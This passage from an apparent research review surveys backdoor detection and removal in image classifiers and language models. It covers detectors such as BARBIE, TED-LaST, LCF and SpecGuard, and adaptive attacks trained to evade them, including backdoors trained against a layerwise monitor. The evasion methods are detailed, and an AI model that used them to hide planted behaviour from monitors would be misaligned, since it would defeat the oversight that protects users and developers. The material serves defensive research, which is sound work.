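A high score means that v_b dominates. Suppose f is linear, and the score for label k minus the score for label b is −2 at v_b and +6 at v_k. In the mixture, the difference is −2(1 − β) + 6β = 8β − 2, which reaches zero at β = 0.25. If an attacker halves both values, to −1 and +3, the activations lie closer together along the direction that decides the label, but the difference still reaches zero at β = 0.25.

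In a pilot test on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues replaced clean images of the target class with triggered images. In a clean model, the two classes they compared averaged scores of 0.52 and 0.44. An ordinary patch backdoor scored 0.65 because triggered activations dominated the others. Adaptive-Patch scored only 0.35 because its triggered activations depend on the rest of the picture and lose their effect when mixed with others. A backdoored model's score can therefore be higher or lower than a clean model's.

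The full detector needs no images. For each label, it searches for one activation that the second half of the network assigns to that label, and another that also suppresses every other label. The second kind brings out whatever is peculiar to a backdoor's target. The detector then computes the scores for all pairs of labels, and compares the scores and their distribution with the range found in known clean models. The second kind of activation matters a lot, since BARBIE's average detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 41% without it.

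On each of four image datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained 200 clean models and 200 backdoored models per attack. BARBIE caught at least 99.6% of the Adaptive-Patch models and all of the Adaptive-Blend models, and wrongly flagged 0.3% to 3.7% of clean models. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse caught only 11% of the Adaptive-Patch models and 16% of the Adaptive-Blend models, while ABS, another earlier detector, which looks for neurons with abnormal responses, caught 96% and 87%. ABS was less consistent than BARBIE, though, and caught only 35% of the Adaptive-Blend models on Imagenette.

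Zhang and colleagues also tried two attacks aimed at BARBIE. One penalised the distance between triggered activations and clean activations of the target class, and the other scattered the triggered activations to make them harder for the search to find. BARBIE caught at least 99.7% of the resulting models. Neither attack penalised abnormal competition scores, so an attack that did might evade BARBIE more often.

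BARBIE did worst against DRUPE, an attack on encoders, which are networks that turn images into activations for other classifiers to use. DRUPE reduces the distance between the whole distributions of triggered and clean activations. BARBIE caught 74% and 86% of the DRUPE models in two tests, compared with 98% and 99% for an earlier encoder attack without this step. BARBIE also examines only the second half of the network, so in principle it would miss a backdoor that operated entirely in the first half and produced an ordinary activation of the target class.

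### Following an input through the layers

Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), a detector from 2024, compares an input's activations with those the defender has stored from some clean, labelled images. At each layer, TED sorts the stored activations by their distance from the input's and records the rank of the first one that belongs to the input's predicted class.

Suppose a clean picture of a cat has ranks of 1, 2, 1 and 1 over four layers. A triggered picture of a dog that the network classifies as a cat might have ranks of 40, 25, 6 and 1, because its nearest neighbours in the early layers are dogs. The two pictures have the same rank only at the last layer. An outlier detector learns how the ranks of clean images vary together and flags inputs that don't fit that pattern. Since TED uses the order of the neighbours, shrinking all the distances in proportion doesn't affect it.

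Poisoned data can still distort the ranks. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, found that under Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, many triggered images stay close to the target class through much of the network. On CIFAR-10, TED caught about 57% of Adaptive-Blend images and 70% of Adaptive-Patch images. On GTSRB, it caught 96% and 45%. (These shares follow from the precision and F1 scores that Mo and colleagues report.)

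TED-LaST makes two changes. The first is to fit a separate outlier detector for each class. TED learns from clean images of all classes together, so a triggered image can pass if its ranks would be normal for some class. TED-LaST compares an image classified as a cat only with clean images of cats. Mo and colleagues had noticed that the changes in rank from layer to layer add up to more for triggered images than for clean members of the target class. In the example above, the total is 2 for the cat and 39 for the dog. When Mo and colleagues added clean images from other classes to a detector's training data, performance dropped, and the first extra class caused the largest drop.

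The second change gives some layers more weight. For each class and layer, TED-LaST links every image to its nearest neighbours and computes the modularity of that network, which measures how much more often members of the class are linked to each other than chance would predict. It multiplies the ranks by a weight that runs from 0 at the layer with the lowest modularity to 1 at the layer with the highest. A small shift in rank therefore counts for more at layers where the class forms a tight group than at layers where even clean images are scattered. This helped most with the triggered images that moved least.

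With both changes, the share of triggered images caught on CIFAR-10 rose to about 93% for Adaptive-Blend and 91% for Adaptive-Patch. On GTSRB, TED-LaST caught 97% of triggered images for Adaptive-Blend and nearly all of them for Adaptive-Patch. It wrongly flagged roughly one clean image in twenty, a rate similar to TED's.

Mo and colleagues then combined more poisoning tricks, including triggers whose target depends on the class of the picture and the strength of the trigger. With the combination that lowered TED's detection rate most on CIFAR-10, TED caught about 44% of triggered images and TED-LaST caught 80%, but the ASR was only 78.3%, compared with 99.8% for a plain patch. On GTSRB, the combination's ASR was 100%, but TED already caught nearly every triggered image there. All these attacks work through poisoned data, and Mo and colleagues didn't optimise any of them against TED-LaST's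 own score.

Another weakness of TED is that it relies on ranks. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *TED++* that a triggered activation can lie far from every clean one and still have a member of the target class as its nearest neighbour. TED then gives it the best possible rank. TED++ estimates how widely clean activations spread at each layer, and assigns the worst rank to any input that lies outside this "tube". It therefore uses distance again, which TED had avoided because changes in distance could fool it. Le and colleagues report near-perfect detection with five clean images per class, whereas TED's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was below 0.7 with fewer than 100 clean images in total.

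### Marks in the weights

A backdoor has to be somewhere in the weights, however well the attacker disguises the activations. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 existing attacks against 17 defences, nine of which try to remove the backdoor by editing or retraining the network.

They first measured how strongly each neuron responds to the trigger by running clean images through the network with and without the trigger and averaging the size of the change in the neuron's output. In the backdoored models, some neurons in a late layer stood out, even when the attack was designed to make activations inseparable. The two findings are compatible because a dog image with the trigger can have activations close to those of cat images but far from those of the same dog image without the trigger.

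Measuring this response requires the trigger, which a defender usually doesn't have. Pruning defences try to find the same neurons in other ways:

- Fine-pruning (FP) deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes the network.
- ANP disturbs the neurons' weights to activate a possible backdoor, and deletes the neurons responsible.
- CLP needs no data. It calculates from the weights how much each channel could amplify a change in its input, and deletes the channels with extreme values.
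- RNP makes the network unlearn its ordinary task and then recover it, which exposes neurons that the ordinary task does not use.

The other five defences fine-tune the whole network. One is plain fine-tuning on clean images. FT-SAM also reduces unusually large weights, I-BAU trains the model to resist input changes that mislead it, and FST pushes the network's features away from their original state. BTI-DBF reconstructs a possible trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

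The table gives ASR and then clean accuracy, in per cent, for four attacks on CIFAR-10. BadNets is the plain patch attack. SSDT requires the attacker to control training. It works only on chosen source classes, varies the trigger from image to image, and adds loss terms that make triggered and clean activations harder to tell apart. Grond is the new attack by Xu and colleagues.

| Defence | BadNets | Adaptive-Blend | SSDT | Grond |
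|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 93.1 | 99.7 / 92.7 | 90.3 / 93.7 | 98.0 / 93.4 |
| FP | 71.7 / 92.4 | 95.5 / 92.1 | 0.8 / 93.4 | 99.7 / 93.1 |
| ANP | 1.1 / 91.6 | 67.7 / 86.5 | 0.6 / 93.9 | 94.0 / 91.4 |
| CLP | 49.0 / 89.0 | 99.6 / 92.5 | 1.2 / 93.7 | 87.9 / 93.3 |
| RNP | 13.8 / 84.0 | 1.6 / 78.6 | 3.3 / 94.0 | 85.2 / 91.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.0 / 91.1 | 98.7 / 92.4 | 0.7 / 93.7 | 94.3 / 91.8 |
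| FT-SAM | 2.8 / 92.0 | 22.4 / 91.2 | 0.6 / 93.2 | 80.1 / 92.0 |
| I-BAU | 76.0 / 92.6 | 37.3 / 85.4 | 3.1 / 90.3 | 93.9 / 90.4 |
| FST | 13.1 / 92.4 | 1.2 / 90.9 | 0.2 / 92.9 | 99.9 / 93.3 |
| BTI-DBF | 13.1 / 91.3 | 7.1 / 89.2 | 1.4 / 90.8 | 99.0 / 91.9 |

Each of the 12 existing attacks failed against at least one of these defences on CIFAR-10. Adaptive-Blend's results varied widely by defence. Three of the four pruning methods left its ASR above 67%, and the fourth lowered clean accuracy by 14 points. FST almost eliminated the backdoor while lowering clean accuracy by less than two points. SSDT failed against every defence, despite its extra loss terms.

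The finding is weaker on larger images. Xu and colleagues tested three of the defences on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. AdvDoor, which uses a faint adversarial pattern as its trigger, kept an ASR of at least 61% against all three, and SSDT kept 76% after FT-SAM and 94% after CLP.

### Hiding the weights as well

Grond's attacker controls training and makes the weights that a pruning defence is most likely to target less conspicuous, which spreads the backdoor over many neurons. As in *DEFEAT*, the trigger is a faint pattern that pushes even clean networks towards the target class. None of the nine defences brought Grond's attack success rate below 80% on CIFAR-10. The lowest rate was 72% on GTSRB, after FT-SAM, and 88% on the ImageNet subset.

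The restraint on the weights accounts for much of this. CLP reduced the attack success rate to 4.0% without the restraint, but only to 87.9% for the full attack. In a second network design, CLP failed with or without the restraint, but FT-SAM reduced the success rate to 2.4% without it and only to 92.0% with it. The restraint also helped other attacks, including Adaptive-Blend, survive ANP.

Xu and colleagues then gave the defender the trigger. For ten of the existing attacks, deleting every neuron whose response exceeded a suitable threshold removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. With Grond, deleting the most responsive neurons damaged clean accuracy. Tan and Shokri found much the same trade-off in 2019 when they pruned networks trained against a discriminator.

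Five detectors that examine a finished model also did badly. Out of 20 Grond models made with the most poison, Neural Cleanse flagged five and two other detectors flagged none. Defenders who have the poisoned training set do better, at least when there is a lot of poison. CT, a defence that searches the training set, found 2,499 of 2,500 poisoned images when they made up 5% of the data. At 0.5%, it found only 90 of 250 and wrongly flagged 6,738 clean images.

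### Does another measurement raise the attacker's cost?

A backdoor that hides in one place does show up in another when the attacker can only poison the training data. Adaptive-Blend evaded the best detectors of 2021, but BARBIE and TED-LaST both catch it most of the time, and several fine-tuning defences remove most of its effect. Grond, which survived the weight-based defences, requires the attacker to control training.

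An attacker who has that control gives up very little performance. Without any defence, Grond's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is slightly higher than that of BadNets, and its ASR is only two points lower. Each new measurement mostly seems to start another round of attack and defence, because training can often suppress a property that a defender can compute. Researchers keep proposing new measurements. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* looks at how each training example influences the model's parameters. In its experiments, silhouette scores for poisoned and clean data were 122% higher on average than for ordinary activations.

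It is less clear what would happen if a defender used several measurements at once. Xu and colleagues ran 17 defences, but not BARBIE, TED or the clustering and spectral detectors. Their evidence that Grond also blends in among clean activations is mainly two-dimensional plots and the failure of FeatureRE, a detector that relies on separable features. Zhang and colleagues and Mo and colleagues mostly tested attacks designed to fool other detectors. Spreading a backdoor over many neurons might make its competition scores or its path through the layers more conspicuous, but these experiments don't test that.

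Many detectors also share a weakness that has little to do with where they search for a backdoor. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, note that most methods for finished models rely on the target class having an extreme score relative to the other classes. These methods fail if a clean class is naturally extreme, or if the backdoor's features are weak next to those that define the class. BARBIE avoids the first problem by comparing a model with known clean models, but it needs a supply of such models.

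The result most relevant to directional ablation is that a defender who knew the trigger still could not delete Grond's neurons without substantially harming the model's normal performance. This doesn't show that ablation would also fail. A neuron is one coordinate of an activation, and a single direction can have small components along hundreds of coordinates. If Grond's trigger moved every image's activations in the same direction, deleting that direction might remove the backdoor while leaving all the neurons in place. Xu and colleagues measured the size of each neuron's response separately, so their measurements can't show whether the trigger does this.

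## What happens when a language-model backdoor is trained against a detector?

Tan and Shokri showed that an attacker who controls training can hide an image backdoor from two standard detectors with little loss in the backdoor's success. Unlike the images in that setting, a language model's prompts have no class labels, so a detector has to compare a prompt with ordinary prompts, or the suspect model with another model. Language models also have dozens of layers, and a defender can monitor all of them at once.

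An attacker who knows the detector can train the backdoor to lower the detector's scores on triggered prompts. Evaluating this attack requires measuring both how many triggered prompts the detector still catches and how often the backdoor works when there is no detector (its undefended attack success rate, or ASR). If both fall, evading the detector has weakened the backdoor, but if only detection falls, the backdoor has evaded the detector with little loss of effectiveness. Several research groups have attacked their own detectors this way, though not all of them report both measurements.

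### How Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting works

Min, Pham and Sun (2026) report the most direct test in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. Their detector, LCF, checks each prompt before the model writes anything and blocks prompts that look abnormal. The defender needs 200 clean prompts and access to the model's activations, but not a second model or knowledge of the trigger.

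LCF examines the change from one layer to the next. If h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ at the prompt's last token, the change is

δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ

which is what the next layer adds to the stream. Min and colleagues expect these changes to be fairly regular on ordinary prompts, and to jump when a trigger redirects the model towards the planted behaviour.

To measure a jump, LCF uses the clean prompts to estimate the mean μ_ℓ and standard deviation σ_ℓ of each coordinate of δ_ℓ. A new prompt's score at that layer is

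s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖

Each coordinate is divided separately, and the bars denote the length of the resulting vector. Like SPECTRE's rescaling, this gives more weight to deviations where clean data hardly varies, but it ignores correlations between coordinates.

Scores are naturally larger at some layers than at others, so LCF converts each one to a z-score, z_ℓ, which is the number of standard deviations by which it differs from its clean average. It then combines the z-scores of all the layers:

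D = √(zᵀPz)

P is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the z-scores on clean prompts. Because 200 prompts are too few to estimate the covariances of up to 48 layers well, LCF uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard method that pulls a noisy covariance estimate towards a simpler one.

P makes D sensitive to unusual combinations of layers. Suppose the z-scores of two layers have a correlation of 0.8 on clean prompts. D is 2.1 if both are +2, because these layers often rise together, but 6.3 if one is +2 and the other is −2. An attacker therefore has to keep the change at each layer ordinary and preserve the usual relationship between layers.

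Min and colleagues tested LCF on 56 backdoored models, covering four chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, seven types of trigger and two planted behaviours (negative sentiment and refusing to answer). Without a defence, average ASR was at least 97% for each chat model. LCF reduced it to 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B, 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, 6.8% on Qwen2.5-14B and 9.4% on Llama-3-8B. The last two averages each include one backdoored model whose ASR stayed at about 77%. Min and colleagues exclude these two models from their headline figures because both models also showed the planted behaviour on clean prompts.

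LCF also blocked many harmless prompts. Its threshold was meant to block 10% of clean prompts, but it blocked an average of 12.5% to 15.7%, depending on the chat model. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger, a service that handled 10,000 prompts would block at most 10 triggered prompts and about 1,500 harmless ones. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more triggered prompts through.

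### Training against every layer at once

For the adaptive test, Min and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the whole method and directly penalises D on triggered prompts. They used Llama-3-8B, the negative-sentiment behaviour and three triggers: a single word (BadNet), a longer contextual phrase (Sleeper) and a prefix that resembles an instruction (VPI). They also tested a simpler detector that monitors only the third-from-last layer.

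The table gives the ASR that remains after detection, in per cent. The first number in each cell is for LCF and the second is for the single-layer detector.

| Pressure to evade | BadNet | Sleeper | VPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Low | 0.0 / 27.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Medium | 15.5 / 97.0 | 2.0 / 98.5 | 0.0 / 35.0 |
| High | 16.5 / 90.0 | 4.0 / 97.0 | 76.5 / 100.0 |

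LCF, which monitors every layer, caught every triggered prompt when the backdoor was trained with low pressure to evade detection. At higher pressure, the results depended on the trigger, and most VPI prompts eventually evaded it. The single-layer detector did much worse, and Min and colleagues conclude that suppressing the signal at every depth is fundamentally harder than suppressing it at one. Against ordinary backdoors, the two detectors had performed about equally well on three of the four chat models, so on those models the main benefit of monitoring every layer appeared only when the attacker adapted.

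Min and colleagues also suggest that there is a limit to how much an attacker can gain from training against the detector. The attack success rate (ASR) for BadNet and Sleeper barely rose between medium and high pressure, and they think more pressure would stop the backdoor from working. This is conjecture, because they don't report the adaptively trained models' ASR without the defence.

The single-layer results even count against it. Min and colleagues don't say outright that these results come from the same trained models. If they do, and if ASR counts only prompts that produced the planted behaviour, then the BadNet backdoor still worked on at least 90% of triggered prompts at high pressure, and the VPI backdoor worked on all of them while evading LCF on 76.5%, so hiding the backdoors barely reduced how often they worked. However, Min and colleagues define ASR in this experiment as the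 share of triggered inputs that pass the detector. If they applied that definition literally, the table doesn't show whether the backdoors still worked.

The VPI results are another reason to doubt the ceiling. If the tests had stopped at medium pressure, VPI would have looked like the easiest of the three backdoors to detect. Stable detection between two levels of pressure is therefore weak evidence that BadNet and Sleeper would stay detectable at a third.

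The choice of task may also have favoured LCF. On Llama-3-8B with the other planted behaviour, refusing to answer, 30% of prompts with one type of trigger passed LCF without adaptive training. The attacker also computed D from clean prompts on the original model, while the defender calibrates on the finished, backdoored model, so the attacker was minimising a slightly outdated score.

A backdoor can evade LCF and still shift activations in a direction that ablation can target. The residual stream of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so after rescaling, an ordinary change has a typical length of √4096 = 64. Suppose a trigger shifts the change at one layer by 10 standard deviations in a fixed direction. The typical length rises only to √(4096 + 100), or about 64.8. If the coordinates varied independently, that would be about one standard deviation above the clean average, which is easy to miss.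 A defender who knew the trigger could easily find the shift by comparing average activations on triggered and clean prompts. The shift could also persist in the residual stream at later layers, although δ reflects it only at the layer where it enters.

### Comparing the suspect with a copy

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, designed a detector for auditors who receive a finished model and don't know what to look for. The auditor takes a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The score of a prompt x is the distance between the two models' activations, added up over layers:

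s(x) = Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ(copy, x) − h_ℓ(suspect, x)‖

A second version of the score compares only the directions of the activations, not their lengths. The auditor scores 518 groups of ten prompts on many topics and reads the highest-ranking groups for clues.

The groups don't have to contain the trigger. In one test, the backdoor made the model quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. One group contained ordinary prompts about Harry Potter, which didn't set off the backdoor, but that group still ranked first out of 518.

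An attacker can't know the auditor's copy in advance, but can expect it to resemble the public model on ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore penalised the distance between the suspect model's activations and the public model's. They applied this penalty on near misses, which are prompts close to the trigger that should not set off the backdoor, and then on near misses together with ordinary instructions.

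| Prompts used for matching | Pressure | Backdoor works when it should | Backdoor misfires | Rank of the Harry Potter group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Near misses | Low | 43% | 6% | 9 |
| Near misses | Medium | 44% | 13% | 14 |
| Near misses | High | 35% | 8% | 16 |
| Near misses and ordinary instructions | Low | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| Near misses and ordinary instructions | Medium | 31% | 4% | 22 |
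| Near misses and ordinary instructions | High | 13% | 2% | 86 |

In this experiment, detection and attack success did fall together. Even low pressure cut the backdoor's success rate by more than half, and in the attack that hid the group best, the backdoor worked only 13% of the time.

Haselhorst and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that an attacker can't defeat the method with an added loss term without sacrificing the backdoor. In one case the backdoor worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. A backdoor that works about half the time may be good enough for an attacker who can try again.

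The attacker also matched activations only on prompts without the trigger, although the suspect and the copy differ most on triggered prompts. The table covers a neighbouring topic rather than the trigger, so it doesn't show how a more direct attack would affect the trigger's own score. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only this one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

Some independent evidence suggests that the signal and the backdoor are linked. When Haselhorst and colleagues followed the backdoor through ordinary training, the neighbouring group entered the top 5% within the first few dozen steps, while the backdoor was still misfiring often, so the activations had changed before the behaviour became reliable. This link is less useful for meaningless triggers, such as an arbitrary string of characters. They have no neighbouring topics, so an auditor who doesn't already have the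 string is unlikely to find it.

### Penalising distance but not direction

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) combines a detector with a method for removing the backdoor. The detector adds two scores together. The first is the distance between an input's activations and the average for clean inputs at the three most informative layers, measured relative to the normal spread. For the second, DUP adapts spectral signatures to a single input. It stacks the changes between successive layers into a matrix and divides the largest singular value by the sum of all the singular values.

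For example, singular values of 5, 4 and 3 give a score of 5/12, or 0.42, while 9, 2 and 1 give 0.75. A high score means the changes between layers lie mostly along one direction. To remove the backdoor, DUP trains the model to move away from its earlier outputs on the inputs that DUP flags, while preserving its answers on clean inputs.

Hu and colleagues then tested backdoors trained with a penalty on the distance between triggered activations and clean activations of the target class, at every layer. They used BERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. After DUP had treated the model, the penalty made only a modest difference to ASR:

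| Trigger | ASR after DUP, ordinary backdoor | ASR after DUP, adaptive backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Fixed sentence | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Writing style | 5.8% | 12.3% |
| Sentence structure | 5.5% | 8.4% |

Hu and colleagues credit the spectral score, which they say is still useful when triggered and clean activations are close together. They don't report how many adaptive inputs the detector caught, so this explanation is untested. On ordinary backdoors in BERT, adding the spectral score raised AUROC by at most about one percentage point.

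The removal step might also work when the detector catches only some triggered inputs, because training on those could weaken the model's response to the rest. That would help the defender, but it wouldn't show that the detector was still reliable. Hu and colleagues also don't report how well the adaptive backdoors worked before DUP, so some of the low ASR might be because the penalty had already weakened them.

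### Reading the output instead

An attacker wants the model's output to change when the trigger appears, so a detector that reads outputs measures something close to the attacker's goal. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. Its detector, BEAT, needs no access to activations or weights.

BEAT uses a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. It appends each incoming prompt to the probe and samples the first few words of several replies. If the prompt contains the trigger, the model usually stops refusing the probe. BEAT measures how much these replies differ in meaning from replies to the probe alone. Its average AUROC was 99.6% across the main tests, which included the closed model GPT-3.5-turbo.

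Yi and colleagues tried two ways of evading BEAT. In one, they reduced the number of poisoned training examples from 50 to 10. The attack success rate fell gradually, but BEAT's AUROC stayed above 99%. In the other, they used a sentence structure as the trigger, which BEAT might disrupt by adding the prompt to a probe. AUROC fell to 93.7%, but recovered to 96.5% when BEAT used three probes.

Neither attack trained the backdoor to lower BEAT's score. To lower it, an attacker would need a trigger that makes the model comply with the accompanying request but still refuse the probe. Yi and colleagues didn't test such a backdoor, so their results don't show how much less successful the attack would be.

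Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, provide a theoretical argument that evasion has a cost. Their detector uses speculative decoding, a common way of making language models faster. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large target model accepts or rejects them. If p and q are the target's and draft's probabilities for the next token, the chance that the target accepts a proposal is

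α = Σ_x min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 − TV(p, q)

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. When a trigger redirects the target model, a clean draft model still predicts a normal reply, so the acceptance rate usually drops. SpecGuard flags replies with unusual acceptance rates. This adds almost no computation, because the service already makes the acceptance decisions.

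Let p_c be the target's distribution without the trigger and p_t its distribution with it. By the triangle inequality, TV(p_t, q) is at least TV(p_c, p_t) − TV(p_c, q). The drop in acceptance therefore satisfies

α_c − α_t ≥ TV(p_c, p_t) − 2TV(p_c, q)

Suppose that the planted behaviour, when it appears, lies at a distance Δ from the model's normal output, and that the model behaves normally whenever the backdoor fails. Then TV(p_c, p_t) = ASR × Δ, and

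α_c − α_t ≥ ASR × Δ − 2TV(p_c, q)

To reduce the guaranteed drop, the attacker has to lower the ASR or choose a behaviour closer to normal output. If Δ = 0.9 and TV(p_c, q) = 0.2, a backdoor that always works lowers the acceptance rate by at least 0.5. At an ASR of 50%, the guaranteed drop is only 0.05, and below about 44% no drop is guaranteed. If the draft matches the target poorly, with TV(p_c, q) at 0.45 or more, no drop is guaranteed at the same Δ even with an ASR of 100%.

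The formula also limits how conspicuous a hidden backdoor can be, but it doesn't limit how harmful it can be. Insecure code may differ from safe code by only a few tokens, so its average Δ over the whole reply could be small. A model that suddenly writes abuse would have a much larger Δ.

Wen and colleagues report that tests with an attacker who trains for stealth confirm the trade-off. They also consider an attacker who dilutes the signal by following the planted behaviour with ordinary text. If the first 20 tokens have an acceptance rate of 30% and the next 180 have a rate of 80%, the average over all 200 is 75%. To counter this, they recommend scoring the early tokens separately.

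LCF, DUP and activation-matched finetuning have no comparable formula that ties their scores to attack success rate. Activations that lead to different outputs can't be identical, but a particular detector can still give them the same score.

### How hard did the researchers attack?

Researchers who test their own detector have little incentive to keep improving an attack once the detector has survived it. The design of these tests partly supports this concern. Hu and colleagues penalised distance, which is only one of DUP's two scores. Haselhorst and colleagues left the triggered prompts out of the penalty, and Yi and colleagues changed the training data and the trigger but did not target BEAT's score. Of the groups that tested activation detectors, only Min and colleagues penalised the detector's complete score on triggered prompts, and they found the clearest failure.

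The VPI result deserves more weight than the many low numbers around it, because a successful attack is informative whoever ran it. We learn little about a detector from a failed attack unless the attack was strong. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) also showed that attackers can train language-model backdoors so that activation detectors largely fail.

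The optimistic and pessimistic results could both be right, because they depend on what the defender monitors. At medium pressure, between 35% and 98.5% of triggered prompts passed the single-layer detector, while at most 15.5% passed LCF. The order in which the attacker and defender act may also matter. An attacker can compute LCF's score during training, but has only an approximate target if an auditor trains a new copy after receiving the model.

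Researchers also judge success by different standards. LCF misses few triggered prompts partly because it blocks so many clean ones, and a detector limited to 1% false alarms would probably miss more prompts triggering the same backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues count the loss of half a backdoor's success as a win for the defender, although an attacker might accept that loss.

A more decisive experiment would have an independent team attack a detector that its designers can no longer change. The team would train the backdoor increasingly hard to evade the detector until either detection or the backdoor failed, and report the attack success rate without the defence alongside the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. If the backdoor consistently failed first, across several triggers and behaviours, the optimistic view would have much stronger support. Ablating the mean-difference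 direction in the adaptively trained models would also help, because a backdoor that evades a detector may still depend on that direction.

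## Does deleting one direction remove a backdoor that nobody tried to hide?

To tell whether an attacker has made a backdoor resistant to ablation, we need to know how well ablation works on ordinary backdoors. Researchers have recently measured this in image classifiers and language models. In both cases the defender knew the trigger, and none of the experiments tested a backdoor designed to resist removal.

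### Image classifiers

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers that classify images. These models cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. An extra "class token" collects information from the patches, and its final activation determines the predicted class.

The models came from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers, and covered seven attacks. Some use a fixed patch as the trigger, one blends a cartoon picture into the whole image, and others warp or alter each image in ways that are hard to see.

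To compute the direction, Karayalçin and colleagues ran the same training images through the model with and without the trigger and took the mean difference in activations at each layer. Because the images come in matched pairs, the rest of each picture cancels out.

Each layer gives a different direction, so they had to choose one. They added each direction to the activations of clean images and measured how many the model assigned to the attacker's class. They also subtracted it from the activations of triggered images and measured how many returned to their true class. They chose the layer at which the combined success of these two tests rose most over the previous layer. They then orthogonalised the patch embedding and every attention and MLP output matrix against that layer's direction.

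The table shows average percentages for the 33 models whose backdoors originally worked at least 90% of the time. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are sets of small photographs in 100 and 200 classes, respectively. Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered images that the edited model assigns to their true class.

| Dataset | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Recovered accuracy |
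|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 95.4 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 | 15.9 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 51.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 | 1.3 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 56.4 |
| All | 33 | 97.7 | 6.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 64.7 |

Recovered accuracy on triggered images is 64.7%, compared with a clean accuracy of 82.0%. A full repair would make the two about equal. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the difference to the trigger itself, which distorts the image and would make it harder to classify even without a backdoor.

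Their detailed results partly support this. In one CIFAR-100 model with a BadNets patch, recovered accuracy was 80.7% and clean accuracy was 81.8%, so the repair was almost complete. In a model with another fixed trigger, TrojanNN, ASR also fell to zero, but recovered accuracy was only 55.7%, while clean accuracy was 81.6%. Measuring how much of that gap comes from distortion would require showing the same triggered images to a model without a backdoor.

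The edit may also make the model worse at recognising the target class. In the detailed results, recall (apparently the share of the target class's clean images that the model still recognises) fell from 91% to 70% in the BadNets model and from 90% to 0% in the TrojanNN model. This barely affects average accuracy, because losing one class out of 100 lowers it by at most one percentage point.

If that reading is right, the ASR could be zero even if the model still reacts to the trigger, because a model that never predicts the target class always has an ASR of zero. Deleting the direction probably stops the model from predicting that class because late layers represent a triggered image much like a member of the class, so a direction computed there mixes the trigger's signal with the evidence for the class, and deleting it removes both.

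The edit clearly failed only on the blended trigger on CIFAR-100. With 5% of the training data poisoned, it reduced ASR only from 99.5% to 53.9%, and recovered accuracy was 22.8%. ASR fell below 5% for every other attack, so the blended models account for most of the average ASR of 15.9% on this dataset.

One possible reason is that this trigger covers the whole image. Each patch contains a different piece of the cartoon, so in the early layers the model has to detect different features at different positions, and no single direction represents all of them. That can't be the full explanation, because the edit did remove the blended backdoors on CIFAR-10.

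### Editing a language model when the trigger is known

Kim and colleagues tested their method, NEEDLE, on two language models of about four billion parameters, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. They planted three behaviours in each: insulting the user, refusing harmless requests, and inserting a fake API key into code. Each behaviour had two versions, one triggered by a made-up word and one by a line giving the current year. The simulated attacker could only poison the data.

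NEEDLE edits the weights without any gradient training. It has to avoid one side effect in particular, because backdoor directions overlap with the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests, and deleting the first can weaken the second. The method works as follows:

1. At each layer, take the mean difference between activations on responses to about 100 triggered prompts and on responses to the same prompts without the trigger.
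2. Remove from this difference its component along the average ordinary activation, and scale the result to length one. This gives the backdoor direction b.
3. Compare responses in which the model refused harmful requests with responses in which it complied. The average difference gives one refusal direction, and a singular value decomposition of the variation around it gives three more. These four directions form the columns of a matrix R.
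4. Edit the attention and MLP output matrices so that they no longer write along b but still write the same amount along each refusal direction.
5. Repeat the edit layer by layer from layer 12 to layer 34. After each edit, adjust the MLP output matrix slightly to correct any drift in the refusal components that earlier edits have caused.

The edit in step 4 replaces each matrix W with

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², where u = b − RRᵀb

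The vector u is the part of b orthogonal to the refusal directions, so subtracting a multiple of u doesn't change any refusal component. Dividing by ‖u‖² makes the multiple just large enough to cancel the component along b.

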